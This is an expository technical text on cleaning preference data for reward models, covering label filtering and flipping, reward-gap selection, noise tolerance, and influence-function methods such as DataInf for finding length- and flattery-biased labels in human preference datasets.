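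### Filtering 40 million pairs with human help

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran such a check on a much larger collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had labelled many of these pairs. People labelled a small part under a strict protocol, using a search engine for factual claims and a language model to run any code. Other language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, Liu and colleagues had about a million pairs and two reward models for filtering the rest. One was the best model so far, and the other, the "gold" model, was trained only on human-verified labels.

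The uncurated data barely improved the reward model. In an experiment with an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs and got a reward model no better than the seed model they had trained before curation began. During the eight earlier rounds, the average benchmark score stayed between 70.0 and 72.5 with the original labels but rose from 71.0 to 79.0 with filtered data, although the filtered sets were smaller. The test did not compare sets of equal size, but the amount of uncurated data made so little difference that a random subset as small as the filtered one would probably also have scored in the low seventies.

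Liu and colleagues then took discarded pairs, flipped their labels and put them back. This raised the score after eight rounds from 79.0 to 83.0. In the final models, adding flipped pairs from the 14 million discarded ones raised the average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Some of that gain may come from having more usable data, but the flipped pairs could hardly have helped if most of the original labels had been right.

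Liu and colleagues checked how often the filter was correct by asking people to judge random samples of kept and flipped pairs. They did the same for two older reward models from the same company.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agree with the kept label | People agree with the flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
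| Best model after eight rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The smaller, older model corrects 57 of every 100 labels it flips and makes the other 43 wrong. The two new models together correct 92 and make 8 wrong. A reward model's disagreement with a label is therefore weak evidence of a mistake unless the reward model was trained on reliable labels.

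The same difference showed up in training. Liu and colleagues repeated the eight rounds with the best reward model and language-model judges but without human guidance. Filtering reached a score of only 74.2. Putting flipped pairs back gave 74.5, though it had lowered the score at seven of the nine stages, counting the seed data as the first.

Flipping labels is riskier than discarding them. If a developer flips every label that conflicts with the reward model's prediction, the labels become exactly as accurate as the reward model, so flipping helps only if the reward model is more accurate than the annotators were. Suppose the labels and the reward model are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 74.5% of pairs, and about 97% of the labels in those pairs are correct. Discarding the other pairs therefore raises label accuracy from 85% to about 97%,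 although half of the discarded labels were correct. Flipping the labels in those pairs instead leaves overall accuracy at 85%.

The 97% figure is too high because real mistakes are not independent. People agreed with only 69% to 72% of the labels that the two older reward models kept. The annotator and the reward model probably make the same mistakes on difficult pairs.

### Filters tested on other datasets

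Atla, which builds models that judge other models' answers, ran the size-matched comparison in *Atla Selene Mini* (2025). Its judge writes a critique followed by a verdict, so it is not a reward model in the usual sense, though one of its tasks is to pick the better of two responses. Atla used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to select examples from a large dataset (20,000 in one case), then trained one judge on these and another on the same number of random examples from that dataset. Selection helped a lot on some datasets and made little difference on others. Atla used these tests to decide which datasets to filter, so the finished judge's strong results do not imply that filtering helps in general.

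Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, audited five open datasets that developers use for DPO, including UltraFeedback and a HelpSteer dataset. In four of them, an independent reward model disagreed with 20% to 30% of the labels, close to the quarter that Wang and colleagues' ensemble had disagreed with in Anthropic's data. The rate was lower in the fifth dataset, which consists of code, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easier to spot. These rates are not estimates of how many labels are wrong, because in the calculation above a disagreement rate of about 25% arose when only 15% of the labels were wrong.

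Djuhera and colleagues next removed the contradicted pairs and trained policies with DPO. For both language models they tried, the average score over 14 benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points on all five datasets. This consistency is encouraging, particularly as the filtered datasets were smaller. However, they did not compare this with random removal, and some of the datasets may be so repetitive that removing pairs at random would not have lowered the scores.

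The filter also failed in one setting. When Djuhera and colleagues pooled all five datasets and filtered the pool by reward alone, the Llama policy averaged 51.7, compared with 54.0 for the best single dataset, TuluDPO, without any filter. The score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, fell from 22.7 to 13.8. For their best mixture, which averaged 56.0, they also selected well-written prompts and added back examples of tasks that had become too rare. Filtering each pair separately does not prevent the removal of most examples of a particular skill.

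### Strong pairs are not always the most useful

If strength measured utility well, the pairs with the widest reward gap should train the best models. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested this on policies in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), with a random third of the data as the control. They scored each response by its similarity to an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o, without looking at the preference labels. They grouped together the third of the prompts whose responses varied most in score, then divided the rest by average score into a high-quality third and a low-quality third.

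The table gives AlpacaEval win rates for a Llama policy trained on UltraFeedback. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a reference model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not need the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| Third with the widest score gaps | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Low-quality third with narrow gaps | 11.6% | 5.2% |
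| High-quality third with narrow gaps | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| All data | 18.2% | 17.5% |

The pairs with the widest gaps did worse than a random third with both methods. The high-quality third did much better than random, and with SimPO it beat the full dataset. The pattern was weaker elsewhere. With a Mistral-based policy trained with DPO, the win rate was 6.7% for the high-quality third and 6.8% for the random third. On a smaller dataset with human labels, all the groups performed similarly. Lee and colleagues suggest that pairs with wide gaps are too easy to teach the policy much, while pairs of good responses show it finer distinctions.

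A wide gap can also come with many irrelevant differences. One response may be more accurate than the other but also longer, more cheerful and full of emojis, and the policy can learn any of these. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, divided the reward gap by a measure of how different the two responses are:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward gap, $e_\Delta$ is the number of word pieces that must change to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the starting model. Huang and Goyal trained policies on many versions of a dataset and compared each version's average reward gap and average DCRM with the policy's improvement on AlpacaEval. The reward gap alone correlated with improvement at 0.43, and DCRM at 0.59. These correlations are across whole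 datasets, so they do not measure how well either number would rank individual pairs.

There is also a theoretical argument for clear preferences. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, studied regret, the amount of true reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward model ranks first. Let $\delta$ be the average squared error of the learned rewards. Without further assumptions, the regret is at most a constant times $\delta^{1/3}$. If the best response usually beats its rivals by a clear margin, the bound improves to a constant times

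$$\delta^{1/(3-2\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when preferences are clearer. With $\delta = 0.001$ and the constants set to 1, the bound is 0.1 without a margin, about 0.03 with $\alpha = 0.5$, and close to 0.001 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. When one response is far better than the others, the reward model can misjudge the scores somewhat and still rank it first.

This theorem concerns how clear people's preferences are across the prompts on which the model will be used. Deleting unclear pairs from the training data does not make preferences on those prompts any clearer, so the theorem does not directly support filtering.

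### Why reward models tolerate random mistakes

Shen and colleagues found that reward models can withstand a surprising number of wrong labels. They proposed three measures for comparing preference datasets. Effective sample size describes how accuracy grows with the number of pairs. Noise invariance is the share of its original accuracy that a reward model keeps when a given share of the labels is flipped at random. Information content is how different the two responses in a pair are, based on the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

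To test information content, Shen and colleagues compared training on pairs with clearly different responses to training on a random sample of the same size. The selected pairs were hardly better for models with a billion parameters or more. Only the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, often benefited from them.

To measure noise invariance, they flipped 30% of the labels in each of four datasets and retrained reward models based on four language models. The retrained reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Anthropic's data with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave the lowest figure, and UltraFeedback gave some of the highest. Because guessing already gives 50% accuracy, these percentages understate the loss. If the original accuracy was 70%, keeping 95% of it means 66.5%, a modest loss, while keeping 79% means about 55%, which removes most of the reward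 model's advantage over guessing.

The tolerance comes from the way random flips change the probabilities. Suppose people prefer one response with probability $q$, and a fraction $p$ of the labels is flipped at random. The share of labels favouring that response becomes

$$q' = (1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q' - \tfrac12 = (1-2p)\left(q - \tfrac12\right).$$

Flipping labels with probability $p = 0.3$ shrinks a 90% preference to 66%. This remains above 50%, so a reward model with enough data still ranks the two responses correctly, but with less confidence. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities gathered around 0.5 instead of reversing. On UltraFeedback, the predictions became better calibrated (closer to the actual frequencies) because the original model had been overconfident.

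Randomly flipping the labels of close pairs reduces the information in each label to about $(1-2p)^2$ of its original value, where $p$ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 30%, this is 0.16, so the developer needs roughly six times as many labels to learn the same preference equally well. Mistakes already in the data add to the loss. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, flipping 30% at random leaves 38% wrong, which is not far from the 50% expected by chance. This may be why flipping sometimes worked badly on Anthropic's data, where Wang and colleagues found so many doubtful labels.

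A reward model can tolerate many wrong labels even when the weakest fifth is harmful by itself. Take 1,000 pairs of one kind, 800 of them correctly labeled, and suppose again that the reward model fits a single number to all of them. Trained on all 1,000, it fits the majority of the labels and ranks every pair correctly. Sorting by strength puts the 200 wrong labels in the bottom fifth, so a model trained only on that fifth ranks every pair the wrong way round. Removing that fifth from the full data leaves reward accuracy unchanged, because the ranking was already correct.

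Filtering can raise accuracy when there are too few labels of some kind for the mistakes to average out, or when most labels of that kind are wrong in the same way. More data doesn't fix mistakes that most labels share. Such mistakes would help to explain why 12 million more uncurated pairs helped Liu and colleagues so little, although many of those pairs may also have been irrelevant to the benchmarks. An ensemble trained on the same labels is poorly suited to finding shared mistakes, because it gives its lowest scores to labels that disagree with the majority and positive strengths to mistakes that most annotators make. Developers need trusted labels from outside the training data to catch them.

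## Influence functions used to find biased labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data

Trusted labels can expose a mistake that most annotators share, but a developer still has to find which training labels caused the reward model's errors on the trusted ones. Influence functions are one way to do this. Hampel introduced them in robust statistics in 1974 to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly less, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied them to reward models and looked for labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data that favoured long or flattering replies over better ones.

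### From the leave-one-out effect to a formula

Training a reward model minimises the average loss over $n$ preference pairs,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta).$$

Instead of deleting label $i$ outright, imagine reducing its weight by a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $J(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the label has its full weight, and at $\varepsilon = 1/n$ it has none. Let $\theta(\varepsilon)$ be the parameters at the minimum. The slope there is zero, so

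$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) = \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon)).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla \ell_i$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. Removing the label therefore shifts the parameters by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$, and the leave-one-out effect on the validation loss $L$ is

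$$L(\theta_{-i}) - L(\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

The influence score is the right-hand side without the factor $1/n$, which is the same for every label and does not affect the ranking.

In the formula, the training gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss on label $i$ fastest, and the validation gradient $\nabla L$ is the equivalent direction for the trusted pairs. If the two directions roughly agree, fitting the label also lowers the loss on the trusted pairs, and the score is positive. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ accounts for how tightly the other training labels constrain the parameters. Removing one label hardly moves the parameters in directions where the loss curves steeply, but can move them a long way where it is nearly flat.

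The derivation assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Otherwise $H$ may have no inverse, and retraining may end at a different point. The derivation also assumes that training has converged to the lowest point, because it requires a slope of zero, which occurs only there. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies both assumptions, but neural networks usually satisfy neither.

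### A reward model with one parameter

Suppose again that a reward model fits a single number $b$, a bonus for answering a question instead of refusing. Of the labels on the 100 training pairs, 50 favour the answer and 50 favour the refusal, so $b = 0$. Every trusted label in the validation set favours the answer.

A training label that favours the answer has the loss $-\log\sigma(b)$, whose slope at $b = 0$ is $-0.5$. A flipped copy of the label has the loss $-\log\sigma(-b)$, with a slope of $+0.5$. The validation slope is $-0.5$. The second derivative of both losses is $\sigma(b)(1-\sigma(b)) = 0.25$, so $H^{-1} = 4$. The two influence scores are

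$$\text{correct label: } (-0.5)\times 4 \times(-0.5) = +1, \qquad \text{flipped label: } (-0.5)\times 4\times(+0.5) = -1.$$

Dividing by 100 gives a predicted rise of 0.01 in the validation loss from removing one correct label, and a predicted fall of 0.01 from removing one flipped label. The model is simple enough to check these predictions. Removing one correct label changes $b$ to $\ln(49/50)$ and raises the validation loss by 0.0102, while removing one flipped label lowers the loss by 0.0101.

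The scores are equal in size only because the labels are evenly split. With 200 pairs and 180 labels for the answer, as in the egg example, $b$ is 2.20 and the scores become $+0.11$ for a correct label and $-1$ for a flipped one. The flipped label's score is larger in size because the label contradicts what the reward model has learned. Removing that label would lower the validation loss but, as before, leave reward accuracy unchanged.

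Min and colleagues use the opposite sign convention. Like Koh and Liang, they calculate the effect of giving a label more weight, so in their paper a positive score marks a harmful label. Their results appear below with the sign reversed.

### Making the formula affordable

Min and colleagues built their reward model from Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains only small matrices added to it, leaving about 42 million trainable parameters. A Hessian for that many parameters has about 1.8 quadrillion entries and would take about 7,000 terabytes to store.

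To avoid computing it, they started from a method by Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss on training pair $j$. For losses that are the negative logarithm of a probability, such as the Bradley-Terry loss, the average of $g_j g_j^{\top}$ can stand in for the Hessian. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant $\lambda$ along the diagonal, a step known as damping, to make sure that the matrix has an inverse. They then swap the order of averaging and inverting:

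$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} g_j g_j^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\big(g_j g_j^{\top} + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j}\Big(I - \frac{g_j g_j^{\top}}{\lambda + g_j^{\top} g_j}\Big).$$

Each matrix in the sum has a simple inverse, so the influence score reduces to dot products between gradients. This avoids storing or inverting a large matrix.

The swap can introduce a large error. In the example where 180 of 200 labels favor the answer, with Kwon and colleagues' damping, the left-hand side is about 10 and the right-hand side is about 47. With one parameter, the error doesn't change the ranking because it multiplies every score by the same factor, but with millions of parameters it can vary by direction and change the ranking. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer.

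Kwon and colleagues measured DataInf's actual error on RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for the exact formula. On one dataset, the correlation between DataInf and exact scores was 0.64 with LoRA matrices of rank 1, the smallest possible, and the correlations generally fell as the rank rose to 4. Min and colleagues used rank 16. On another dataset, DataInf computed 4,500 scores in 13 seconds, while the exact formula took more than three hours. DataInf also found deliberately flipped labels about as well as the exact formula, and sometimes better. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a correct label on a very ambiguous example can also have a large influence, so even exact influence scores would not detect mistakes perfectly.

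DataInf still needs the gradient of every training pair. Each gradient is 160 MB, so 100,000 pairs take up 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues therefore compressed each gradient to 256 KB. They shuffled its 42 million entries, multiplied each by $+1$ or $-1$ at random, split them into 65,536 equal bins and summed each bin. They used the same shuffle and signs for every gradient.

A small example shows why this preserves dot products. The vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$ have a dot product of 10. If both entries of each vector go into one bin with equal signs, the product of the two sums is $4 \times 6 = 24$. With opposite signs, it is $2 \times (-2) = -4$. These two products average to 10. A single random choice of signs can give a large error, but over thousands of bins the errors mostly cancel.

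For 100,000 pairs, compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92.3 seconds. Without compression, DataInf cannot store the gradients, so it has to compute them at least twice, and it took 28.8 hours. The scores with and without compression had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94, so compression added little error to DataInf's own.

### Finding planted mistakes

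Nobody knows which of Anthropic's original labels are wrong, so Min and colleagues first added errors deliberately. For the length test, they selected a fifth of 15,000 helpfulness pairs and flipped the label wherever the crowdworker had preferred the shorter reply, which changed 6.56% of all the labels. For the flattery test, they had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how sycophantic each reply was, from 1 to 5. They then flipped labels where the preferred reply was slightly less sycophantic, which changed 4.17% of another 15,000 labels.

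They also built a validation set to counter each bias. The "Concise" set has 2,629 held-out pairs in which the shorter reply is preferred, and the "Less Sycophantic" set has 171 pairs in which the less flattering reply is preferred. They then trained a reward model on the altered data, scored every training label and checked whether the flipped labels had the lowest scores.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

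| Score | AUC, length | AUC, flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty between the replies | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance to the nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Distance to the validation set as a whole (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |

The reward model's confidence in a label is close to the preference strength that Wang and colleagues calculated, but it comes from one model instead of ten. Confidence was poor at finding the planted mistakes here, probably because they all favour the same kind of reply, so the model could learn them as a rule. The influence score also did better than asking GPT-4o which reply was more helpful. At the same false alarm rate, the score caught 5.3% more of the length flips and 14.8% more of the flattery flips.

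In the length test, a much simpler rule that flags every label favouring the longer reply would catch all the planted flips but also flag about 72% of the other labels. Its AUC would be about 0.64, so the influence score reflected more than length alone.

An AUC of 0.80 still leaves many false alarms when mistakes are rare. To catch 80% of the length flips, the detector also has to flag 33.6% of the unflipped labels. In a dataset of 15,000, it would flag about 790 flipped labels and 4,700 others, so only one flagged label in seven would be a planted mistake. In the flattery test, it is about one in sixteen. Some of the other flagged labels may be real mistakes by the crowdworkers, but a developer who deleted everything the detector flagged would lose many correct labels.

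Min and colleagues also flipped the labels with the most harmful scores and retrained. When they flipped one and a half times as many labels as they had planted, accuracy on the Concise set rose from 49.9% to 64.1%. This is weak evidence of a better reward model, because they had also used the Concise set to choose which labels to flip. On the pairs in which the longer reply was better, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Combined accuracy across all 6,121 validation pairs was 47% before the flips and 49% after, no better than guessing. The result was more convincing in the flattery test, where accuracy rose from 56% to 72% on the Less Sycophantic set and fell from 74% to 68% on its counterpart. Overall accuracy in that test rose from 64% to 70%, though on only 321 pairs.

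### Checking the crowdworkers' own labels

The more important test used the original, unaltered labels. Min and colleagues scored them against the Concise set, took the 100 that scored as most harmful, and shuffled the replies in each pair to hide which one the crowdworker had chosen. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, then picked the more helpful and honest reply in each pair. They did the same for 100 random pairs, and repeated the exercise for flattery.

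| Labels checked | Judged wrong | Judged right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random, length | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most harmful, flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random, flattery | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one of the flagged pairs, a user locked out of a car asks whom to call. The crowdworker preferred a long reply about an app for getting a jump-start over a short one suggesting the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. A checker could easily see that this label is wrong.

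A label on the length list was more than three times as likely to be wrong as a random one, so using the list saves a lot of work for someone reviewing labels by hand. "Wrong" here means that the checkers preferred the other reply, and some of these disagreements may be matters of taste. The list is a poor basis for automatic deletion, since the checkers agreed with the crowdworker in 38 of the 100 pairs. The lists also cover less than 1% of the 15,000 labels, and the share of mistakes is likely to be lower further down the ranking.

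### Correcting a second labeller's priorities

Influence scores could also show a labeller which of their habits conflict with an expert's. Min and colleagues simulated this with HelpSteer2, whose annotators had rated each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An imaginary expert, Alice, weights these ratings by 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and $-0.33$, and prefers the response with the higher total. A non-expert, Bob, uses other weights, such as 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. If one response scores a point higher on correctness and the other scores a point higher on both complexity and verbosity, Alice prefers the first by 0.90, while Bob prefers the second by 5.

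Min and colleagues trained a reward model on Bob's 8,218 labeled pairs and used Alice's 432 as the validation set. They split Bob's labels at the median influence score into a more helpful and a more harmful half. They then used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups, to find the weights that separated the halves. They used these as Bob's new weights.

Across five versions of Bob, his agreement with Alice rose by an average of 15.8%, from about 73%. The accuracy of a reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2%, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that reward models tolerate many wrong labels. The same procedure made Bob worse when it used distances instead of influence scores.

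The simulation makes Bob's task easier than a real labeller's. He and Alice rate every response identically and differ only in how they weigh the ratings, whereas a real non-expert may not notice that an answer is incorrect. The simulation also assumes that Bob does not have the four ratings for Alice's 432 pairs. If he did, he could estimate her weights directly from her choices, without a reward model or influence scores. The experiment, which Min and colleagues present as a proof of concept, involved no human labellers.

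### How far the scores depend on the validation set

The validation set can be small. In the length test, 50 pairs from the Concise set gave nearly the same AUC as all 2,629, and in the flattery test the AUC levelled off at about 100 pairs. The content of the set matters much more than its size. When Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with held-out pairs in which the longer reply was preferred (the Verbose set), the AUC dropped to 0.202. Reversing the sign of the scores would raise it to 0.798, so the Verbose set separated the flipped labels almost as well as the Concise set, but gave them the best scores instead of the worst.

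The one-parameter example behaves the same way. If every validation label favoured the refusal, the validation slope would be $+0.5$ and the correct label would score $-1$. A less obvious problem arises if the validation labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. Suppose 90% of both sets favour the answer. The reward model already fits that mixture as well as it can, so the validation gradient is zero and every label, right or wrong, scores zero. A validation set drawn at random from the same annotators may therefore be little use for finding the mistakes they share. In the actual experiment, the full validation set still detected some of the bias, though less well than the Concise set.

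The validation pairs also have to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues scored Anthropic's labels using 145 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the more helpful response was shorter, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.620. That is barely above the 0.616 they got from the reward model's confidence, which needs no validation set. The smaller number of pairs cannot explain the drop, since 50 of Anthropic's own pairs had been enough. HelpSteer2's prompts are more varied and its responses come from a newer model, so fitting its pairs probably depends on different parameters.

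A developer can therefore use the scores to find a particular bias only after suspecting it and collecting examples that run against it. The choice of examples may also explain some of the false alarms. The Concise set contains no pair in which the longer reply is better, so a label that rightly favours a thorough answer can look harmful when measured against it.

### Do influence scores predict retraining?

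Min and colleagues showed that their scores help find wrong labels, but did not test how closely the scores match leave-one-out effects, because exact influence estimates are infeasible to compute for a model of this size. Experiments on smaller networks suggest the match may be poor. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) removed training images one at a time, briefly retrained image classifiers starting from their trained weights, and compared the change in loss on a test image with the influence estimate. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.83 for one with 44,000 and 0.24 for ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15.

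These figures come from the 40 or 50 training images with the highest influence. In the smallest network, the estimates were much less accurate for images with middling influence. The results also depended heavily on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped. In a very small network for classifying irises, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

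Retraining may explain part of the mismatch. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more passes without removing any training images, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679. Removing one training image would probably have changed it much less, so a poor correlation could reflect noise in the measured values as well as errors in the estimates.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) extended this idea in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* by dividing the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The first arises because retraining usually starts from scratch, while the formula describes a small move away from the finished model. The second comes from damping, which keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. The third arises because training usually stops before it converges, so retraining also picks up the effect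 of training for longer. The last two are approximation errors, which come from treating a curved relationship as a straight line and from solving the equations only roughly. In nearly all the networks they tried, from small classifiers to a two-layer language model, the first three parts were much larger than the two errors.

They concluded that influence functions approximate a different quantity well, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, one starts from the finished model and raises the loss on one training example, while penalising any change in the predictions for the rest of the training data and any large change in the parameters. The PBRF therefore describes how the finished model would change if it unlearned one label and kept everything else as it was.

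For each of five networks trained on MNIST, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The influence estimates correlated with the results of retraining from scratch at between $-0.55$ and $0.45$, but with the PBRF at between 0.81 and 0.99. Twenty examples are too few to measure a weak correlation precisely, but the difference is far too large to be chance. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also treated influence estimates as approximations of the PBRF, for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also presents the PBRF as a remedy for the poor performance of the original formulation.

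Influence estimates that match the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) but not retraining may well be good enough for finding biased labels, because a label that pulls the finished model away from the trusted pairs deserves a second look, whatever retraining would do. Bae and colleagues found that the PBRF can identify mislabelled examples. But a discard curve measures models retrained without the discarded labels, so for that purpose the estimates need to match retraining.

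Unrolled differentiation avoids the assumption of convexity by following a label's effect through every step of training. It also doesn't require a converged model, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out. It tends to predict the results of retraining better than influence functions do, but takes much more computation. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training runs for long enough, even if the loss is not convex. This helps explain why influence functions work at all in deep networks, but it explains less about a reward model trained for only four passes over its data, like the one Min and colleagues used.

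### Later tests on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested DataInf. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20 examples of harmful advice mixed with harmless ones. They then gave the model a new harmful request and checked whether the training example that DataInf ranked as most influential on its answer was harmful. It was 92.5% of the time with 20 harmless examples, 52.5% with 60, and only 7.3% with 230, which is about the same as picking at random. Simply comparing the model's internal representations of the texts identified a harmful example more than 97% of the time in all three mixtures.

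This result may not apply to Min and colleagues' work, although their planted mistakes were just as rare. Li and colleagues scored the training data against one request at a time, whereas Min and colleagues combined many validation pairs, which should cancel much of the noise. The tasks also differ. Comparing representations works well for finding texts on a similar subject, but flipping a label leaves the prompt and both replies unchanged and only swaps which reply counts as preferred. The two distance measures that Min and colleagues tried, which also use the model's internal representations, did little better than guessing.

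Li and colleagues offer several explanations for the failure. One is that the damping term can outweigh the Hessian in large models, so the formula does little more than compare gradients. Another is that the size of a change in the parameters doesn't reliably indicate how much behaviour changes. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples moved its parameters by the same distance as fine-tuning it on harmless ones, but it complied with 91% of harmful requests after the first and 0.5% after the second. This second explanation applies less to scores that use a validation loss, because the validation gradient in the formula accounts for the direction of the change as well as its size.

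In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues published a more controlled test in *Under the Influence*. They removed every sentence with a particular grammatical feature, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself", from a training corpus. They trained one small language model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, and confirmed that only the first had learned the feature. They then checked whether influence functions traced the skill back to the right sentences. The sentences with high scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the feature. Similarly, some of the preference labels with the most harmful scores may share only a topic or a style of writing with the suspected bias.

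Adding up the scores for a batch of labels introduces a further error. Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation became much less accurate as they removed more examples. In the one-parameter example with 50 labels on each side, the summed scores predict that removing 25 correct labels will raise the validation loss by 0.25, but it rises by 0.41. They predict that removing 25 flipped labels will lower the loss by 0.25, and it falls by 0.29. The scores predict the direction correctly in both cases, but a developer has to remove the labels and retrain to measure the size of the effect.

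## Pruning by influence, and whether a score holds for another model

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) ran this kind of retraining test on a reward model. They gave every training pair an influence score, removed the pairs with the most harmful scores and retrained the model from its original starting point. They also tried a score that leaves out the inverse Hessian and so takes less compute. Comparing the two scores helps to show whether the inverse Hessian is worth computing.

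If pruning by influence works, developers would save a great deal of computation by scoring a dataset once with a small model and reusing the scores for larger models, provided that the same pairs help and harm the larger models.

### Removing the most harmful pairs

The pairs came from TL;DR, a public OpenAI dataset in which crowdworkers chose the better of two summaries of the same post. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias had very little compute, so they kept only about 8,500 pairs with short summaries and left out the posts. Without the posts, their reward model could learn what a good summary looks like but not whether a summary was accurate. They built it from Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, and trained only its LoRA matrices, which have about 1.2 million parameters. Their validation set was a random 100 pairs from the same dataset, which is better for finding careless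 labels than for finding mistakes that most annotators share.

Min and colleagues had approximated the inverse Hessian with DataInf. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias instead used the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a rough guess at $H^{-1}\nabla L$ and improves it step by step. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which software can compute without storing the Hessian itself.

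When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the most harmful 10% of labels, accuracy on 1,000 test pairs rose by 1.5% compared with training on all the data. This gain is not statistically significant, because a test of that size has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, before counting the randomness of training. Removing a random 10% gave lower accuracy than removing the most harmful 10%. With the most harmful 15% removed, the reward model was about as accurate as the one trained on all the data. A developer could apparently drop that much without losing accuracy, though this test could easily miss a loss of one or two points.

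### What the inverse Hessian contributes

Gradient similarity takes less compute than the full influence estimate because it replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, leaving only the dot product $\nabla L^{\top}\nabla \ell_i$. Removing the pairs it ranked as most harmful worked about as well as removing pairs at random, but it was better than the full influence estimate at finding the most helpful pairs. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful, accuracy fell to chance. When they used the influence scores instead, accuracy fell only to about 56%.

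The inverse Hessian corrects for redundancy. Suppose a reward model has two parameters. Thousands of labels affect the first, so the loss curves steeply there, with a second derivative of 10. Few labels affect the second, where the second derivative is 0.1. The validation gradient is $(1, 0.1)$, label A's gradient is $(1, 0)$, and label B's is $(0, 1)$. Gradient similarity scores A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the influence formula scores A at $1/10 = 0.1$ and B at $0.1/0.1 = 1$. A's influence score is low because removing A alone makes little difference when so many similar labels remain.

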